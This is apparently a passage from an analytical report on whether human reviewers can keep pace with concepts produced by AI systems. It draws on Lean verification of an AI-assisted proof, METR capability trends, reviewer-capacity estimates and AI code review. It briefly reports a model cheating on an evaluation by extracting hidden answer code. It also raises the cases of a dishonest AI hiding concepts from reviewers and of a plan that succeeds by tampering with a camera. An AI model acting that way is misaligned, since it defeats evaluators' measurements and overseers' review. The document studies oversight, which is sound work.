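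The same study argues that no general method can translate mathematical writing faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a task that no program can always do. This claim concerns the worst case, so careful people may still be able to translate a particular paper faithfully. But a laboratory can't assume that its software has translated a paper faithfully.

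### Seventeen million lines

The hardest case came on 20 November, six weeks after the October release, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a claim from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out. He released the proof as a Lean library of about 17 million lines. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports him saying that the full proof, if printed, would be far too long for any person to check.

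The Lean community certified it within a day. Its joint statement, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), goes through four questions that Buzzard had proposed on 12 November for any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean:

- **Is the formal statement the right one?** Alpöge used a statement that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
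- **Does the code run?** Dozens of people ran it and got the same file.
- **Does it prove that statement and not a similar one?** Two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found that they matched.
- **Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean?** Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it, including two that come with a proof that they cannot accept a false result.

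The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files. The community thus treated the AI-written code as possibly hostile and still accepted the result, as a reviewer of a possibly deceptive AI would want to be able to do.

Nobody had to learn the new ideas in the proof. The reviewers only had to make sure the formal statement was right, and it is one line long and uses concepts that number theorists have known for over 150 years. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they wrote the statement, before there was any proof to certify. With machine checking, reviewers of this kind of claim need almost no teaching, however unfamiliar the argument is.

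Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that he is presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his knowledge of parts of the subject. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, expects understanding the proof to take time.

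Mathematicians can use a result before they understand it. In a Financial Times report relayed by 72news.ru (*FT*, 2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work by removing some technical complications. According to the report, nobody had yet verified the proof, and Kim doubted whether anyone understood it. If the proof is wrong, any work he has based on it may be wrong too. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College said that mathematicians need to know why something is true as well as that it is true.

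### What the checker takes as given

The proof assistant Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions it is given. It doesn't check whether those definitions match what their author meant, and a small mistake in a definition can make the check useless.

For example, the usual formula for the zeta function is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. The sum settles to a definite value only when the real part of *s* is above 1. The Riemann hypothesis is about values of *s* where the sum doesn't settle, so mathematicians use a standard extension of the function there. Suppose a careless author used the sum everywhere. Mathlib gives the value zero to a sum that doesn't settle, so this version would equal zero throughout the region that matters. Anyone could then write a short, valid Lean proof that the "Riemann hypothesis" is false. Every checker would accept it, and only someone who knew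 what the zeta function is supposed to be would see the problem.

Experts could rule out this kind of slip for the Riemann hypothesis because they knew the zeta function well and had time to examine one line. They may find it much harder when the statement involves a new kind of mathematical object that an AI invented, because they have to learn what the object is before they can know what the certificate certifies. They would therefore still need some teaching, though probably less than the whole proof would require.

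Some plans outside mathematics have a goal that people can state exactly. Microsoft first developed Lean to verify that software works as intended, and a programmer can define exactly what it means for a program to sort a list. An AI could then use any method, as long as it proved that the result is always correct. It's much harder to define what it means for a program not to harm the people who use it.

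Most plans are closer to that second example. In the SmartVault story, engineers could state formally that the camera will keep showing the diamond, and a checker could certify that a sequence of actions achieves this. The certificate would be just as valid if the actions worked by tampering with the camera. To state that the diamond itself stays in the room, someone would have to describe the room, the diamond and everything that could happen to them in a formal language, and then decide whether the description was accurate.

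Similarly, an AI could prove that a plan to stop an epidemic reduces infections in a mathematical model of a city, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the model resembles the city. If the model depends on a quantity that only the AI understands, the reviewer first has to learn what that quantity means, and no proof checker can do that for them.

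## Teaching time against the growth of AI capability

A proof checker saves reviewers from learning an argument only when somebody can state exactly what the argument should prove. For most plans, reviewers still have to learn the concepts, and they can keep up only if they learn them as fast as AI systems produce new ones. Experiments and records from several fields give rough learning times:

| Learner | What they learned | Time | Did anyone test retention? |
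|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners sorting photographs of chicks | One visible contrast | About a minute | No |
| School and college students | One skill, from 65% to 80% correct | About seven attempts, or 21 minutes at three minutes each | No |
| Four chess grandmasters | One AlphaZero concept, from 25% to 47% correct | About an hour | No |
| Sailors on the Digital Tutor course | Troubleshooting ships' networks | 560 to 640 hours | No |
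| Geometers | Perelman's proof | About three years | No |
| Go professionals | Openings played by superhuman programs | Up to two years, hours unrecorded | In effect, because researchers followed their games for years |
| Chess masters | A master's pattern library | 11,053 hours on average | In effect, because ratings come from tournaments |

An expert needs about an hour to learn one new idea, while someone building a library needs thousands of hours. The sailors' course falls in between because it covered a large but limited job and its designers had spent years working out what to teach. These times vary so much that any forecast depends mainly on which kind of learning the AI's plans will require.

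Even the grandmasters' hour is a favourable figure, because researchers had picked teachable concepts for them and reaching 80% might have taken two to two and a half hours. Records from tutoring software suggest that going from 80% to 95% takes about twice as much practice as going from 65% to 80%. Ten hours per concept therefore seems a reasonable guess for a reviewer who already knows the field, but the true figure could easily be two hours or fifty.

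The Go professionals and chess masters kept what they had learned, but they used it every week. A reviewer might need a concept for one decision and then not again for a year, and nobody has tested what people remember of an AI's concept after that long.

### How fast AI systems are improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

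An AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks the AI can do, so a reviewer can't tell from it how quickly work will arrive.

The horizon has grown exponentially, but its *doubling time*, the time it takes to double, depends on the starting year. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161), and 89 days for models since 2024. Progress has probably sped up, but the estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. An earlier, smaller set of tasks gave 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four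 months.

The recent values are the least reliable. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. It now warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest tests on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

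The doubling time seems more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is one person's analysis on a web forum, and it doesn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the results.

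The doubling time may also be getting shorter because AI now helps to build AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this conclusion.

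Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. He estimates that at 80% reliability, AI can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Forecasts based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. He also finds that the length of task AI can handle at that reliability inside OpenAI is growing much more slowly than METR's trend predicts.

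OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. As a rough estimate, if the log odds of success fall by the same amount each time task length doubles, as in METR's curve, the 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) rose from about 51 minutes to 133. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's figures. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling every 19 months. The 80% figures are shaky because they extrapolate far below the task lengths that OpenAI reported, but they agree with Naam about the direction.

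### Task length is not a count of new concepts

A reviewer needs to know how many unfamiliar concepts they will meet each week, and nobody has measured that. Longer tasks don't necessarily involve more new concepts, because an AI can complete them by doing more ordinary steps. A program that would have taken a person a month to write may contain nothing the reviewer couldn't have written, in which case they need time to read it but no teaching.

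The number of new concepts could grow with task length in several ways. If it grows in proportion to task length, the rate at which new concepts arrive doubles whenever the time horizon does. If it grows with the square root of task length, that rate takes twice as long to double. If each doubling of the horizon brings the same number of new concepts, they arrive at a constant rate for as long as the doubling time stays the same.

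The last possibility isn't far-fetched. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The index has been rising steadily for years, so the same progress looks like a straight line on one scale and an exponential curve on the other. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither scale is the true one, because we have no measure of AI capability in which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. If he's right, "AI capability doubles every four months" describes METR's tasks, and we can't use it to deduce how fast concepts will arrive.

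The evidence from board games is mildly reassuring, because AlphaZero and the Go programs seem to have differed from human players much less in their ideas than in their strength. But people had studied chess and Go for centuries. In newer or barely explored fields, AI systems may find many more concepts that no person has.

### A worked estimate

Suppose new concepts arrive at a rate of *a* per week, and this rate doubles every *D* months. A laboratory has *n* reviewers, who each study for *H* hours a week. A concept takes *h* hours to learn, and *r* reviewers have to learn it so that they can check each other's judgement.

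The reviewers have *nH* hours a week between them and each concept uses *hr* of those hours, so they can learn *nH* ÷ (*hr*) concepts a week. After *t* months, *a* × 2^(*t*/*D*) concepts arrive each week. The reviewers fall behind when the second number overtakes the first, which happens after

*t* = *D* × log₂(*nH* ÷ (*h* × *r* × *a*))

The inputs in this example are illustrative. Twenty reviewers each study for 10 hours a week, and two of them learn each new concept, which takes each reviewer 10 hours. Together they have 200 hours a week and each concept uses 20, so they can learn ten concepts a week. If new concepts start at one a week and that rate doubles every four months, it reaches the reviewers' limit after about 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months.

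The laboratory would have little warning before its reviewers ran out of study time. After eight months, they would be using only 40% of it, and an observer could easily conclude that the arrangement was working. After 13 months, they would be using all of it. After 17 months, they would have a backlog of about 77 concepts, or nearly eight weeks of study, and after 21 months the backlog would be about 400 concepts, or 40 weeks of study.

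The next table shows how long the reviewers keep up if concepts take more or less time to learn, for three doubling times that match METR's figures:

| Hours to learn a concept | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 months | 27 months | 43 months |
| 5 | 13 months | 17 months | 28 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 13 months | 21 months |
| 40 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |
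| 100 | Behind at once | Behind at once | Behind at once |

Halving the learning time from ten hours to five adds only four months, because the reviewers can then absorb just one more doubling. Hiring 20 more reviewers has the same effect. Doubling *D* extends the span from 13 months to 27. If *D* were 19 months, as OpenAI's success rates at 80% reliability imply, the reviewers would keep up for more than five years.

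Reviewers have less time if progress speeds up. If the doubling time is four months for the first half-year and two months afterwards, they fall behind in less than ten months.

The formula includes total study hours but not how long a reviewer takes to complete them. This hardly matters for a ten-hour concept, which a reviewer studying 10 hours a week can learn in one week. But if a plan needs a new library that takes 3,000 hours to build, the same reviewer will need almost six years, however many colleagues are studying at the same time.

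If new concepts instead arrive at a constant rate of one a week, the 20 reviewers need a tenth of their study time to learn them. Ignoring forgetting, they could keep up indefinitely with any constant rate up to ten a week. Because people forget, reviewers also have to refresh what they have learned, and at one new concept a week each reviewer would have about five more concepts to maintain every year. If refreshing a concept takes one hour a year, this work would take about 90 years to fill their study time.

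In an intermediate case, the number of new concepts per week starts at one and rises by one every four months, and the reviewers fall behind after three years. Doubling the number of reviewers would delay this by more than three years, compared with four months if arrivals grow exponentially. Whether arrivals grow exponentially affects the result more than any other input, and it's also the input with the least evidence.

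### Specialists and new recruits

Not every reviewer needs to learn every concept, so the worked estimate assumes that only two of the 20 learn each one. If all 20 had to, *r* would be 20, and they would fall behind immediately. Having one reviewer learn each concept instead of two would give them four more months but remove the second opinion.

Specialising can also lower *h*, because experts start closer to the required standard. At the typical rate of improvement in the tutoring records, a novice who starts at 20% correct needs about 48 attempts to reach 95%, and an expert who starts at 75% needs about 20. In the worked estimate, that difference amounts to about five months.

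The drawback is that a plan may depend on several new concepts. If each concept is taught to two reviewers chosen at random, and a plan uses three concepts, the chance that anyone on the team knows all three is about 2%. Teaching related concepts to the same people would raise that chance a great deal, but the laboratory would have to know in advance which concepts would appear together.

Hiring raises *n*, and a laboratory that hired fast enough could in principle keep up indefinitely. OpenAI reports that the time its staff recorded on safety and alignment research rose by 77% between January and September, through new hires and researchers who moved from other work. At that pace, the time would double about every ten months. If reviewers' study hours also doubled every ten months while concepts doubled every four, a team that began with 20 reviewers would fall behind after about 23 months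 rather than 13. This estimate is generous, since most safety researchers aren't reviewers, and new recruits need a pattern library before they can learn a concept in ten hours. To keep up after three years, the laboratory would need more than 1,000 trained people.

### Fewer concepts to learn, and less to learn about each

Reviewers may need to learn only the concepts that a decision depends on, which lowers *a*. When a computer checks a proof, for example, reviewers need to understand only the formal statement, not the argument, so *a* can be close to zero. If one concept in ten mattered to a decision, the reviewers in the worked estimate would have another 13 months.

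But somebody has to decide which concepts matter, and a person who doesn't know a concept can't easily judge whether it can be ignored. If the AI decides, a mistaken or dishonest AI can leave out a concept that would have made a reviewer object. The latent-knowledge report offered no method that was expected to prevent this in the worst case. So outside mathematics and parts of software, there is little evidence that laboratories can safely skip most concepts.

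Judging a plan may also take less knowledge than inventing it, which would lower *h*. People usually learn an idea much faster than its discoverers worked it out, as the LIGO ring suggests. The ten-hour estimate already includes that advantage, since it assumes that someone explains the concept and sets good practice questions. But a judge might not need to understand the concept as deeply as someone who uses it. Stopping at 80% correct instead of 95% would cut the practice by two thirds and add about six months.

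A reviewer needs the higher standard, though, if approving a bad plan would do serious harm. The grandmasters sometimes thought of AlphaZero's move and rejected it, so the hard part for them was judging the idea. A shallow understanding is probably enough when a mistake is easy to spot, such as a wrong sign in a proof, but it is much less useful when the danger is a long-term consequence.

Suppose all of this works at once, so that one reviewer learns each concept, five hours are enough, and only one concept in ten needs teaching. The reviewers could then handle 40 times as many concepts, but they would still fall behind in just under three years if the arrival rate doubles every four months.

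### Letting AI carry part of the review

AI assistants can take over some of the reading and checking, which lowers the human hours needed per concept, *hr*. This saving could grow as the assistants improve. If *hr* halved every four months too, reviewers would never fall behind.

With the worked estimate's inputs, however, the time each of the two reviewers has per concept would fall from about an hour and a half after two years to 12 minutes after three and about 90 seconds after four. The typical student in the tutoring records needs more than 12 minutes to improve at one small skill. At some point, the reviewers would stop learning the concepts and start relying on the assistants' verdicts.

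Something like this has already happened in software, where reviewers mostly had the concepts they needed. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which a colleague normally reads before the changes are added to the product. By April 2026 the number of completed pull requests was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

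| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. So each person gave about the same amount of careful attention, spread over more pull requests. In terms of the worked estimate, *H* stayed about the same and *r* fell, reaching zero for nearly a third of pull requests.

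The quality of the code didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, so other firms may change more slowly. It is fairly strong evidence of what a busy organisation does when AI produces more than its reviewers can check, and here output doubled only about every eight months. But it can't show whether the same shift would be safe when the AI uses ideas its reviewers lack.

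AI assistants also seem weakest at the judgements a reviewer would most like to hand over. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models in its November tests to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can easily train models on coding and mathematics because software can check the answers, but there is no quick test of whether a research direction is good. In OpenAI's own work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run its models.

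An assistant could still help a little by teaching. In the LearnLM trial, pupils learned about as much from a supervised AI tutor as from a good human one, or slightly more. An improvement of that size would shorten *h* enough to add weeks to the span, not years.

### Slowing the arrivals

Developers can also slow down, which raises *D*. This has the largest effect of any change in the worked estimate because it lengthens the whole span instead of adding a few months to it.

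During a complete pause in building more capable models, people would keep using the existing ones, so new concepts would probably keep arriving at the rate reached when the pause began. The value of a pause would therefore depend on its timing. With the same illustrative inputs, a pause after 12 months would hold arrivals at eight concepts a week, and the reviewers could keep up for as long as it lasted. A pause after 16 months would hold arrivals at 16 a week, of which the reviewers could learn ten, so their backlog would grow by six every week.

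Developers have shown some willingness to wait. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns forced OpenAI to abandon its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, and that AI executives have jointly called for a slowdown in research. Cancelling a public release reduces the number of outside users who need to understand a model's work, but it helps the laboratory's own reviewers less if staff keep using the model.

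thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts that collective action by laboratories or governments could slow progress, and reports that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the latent-knowledge report, wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Mother Jones notes that Christiano now sits on OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. Laboratories are also in competition, and Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's evidence was that it could help other developers speed up. A laboratory that slows down alone gives its own reviewers more time to learn, but its rivals' reviewers still have to cope with whatever their own models produce.
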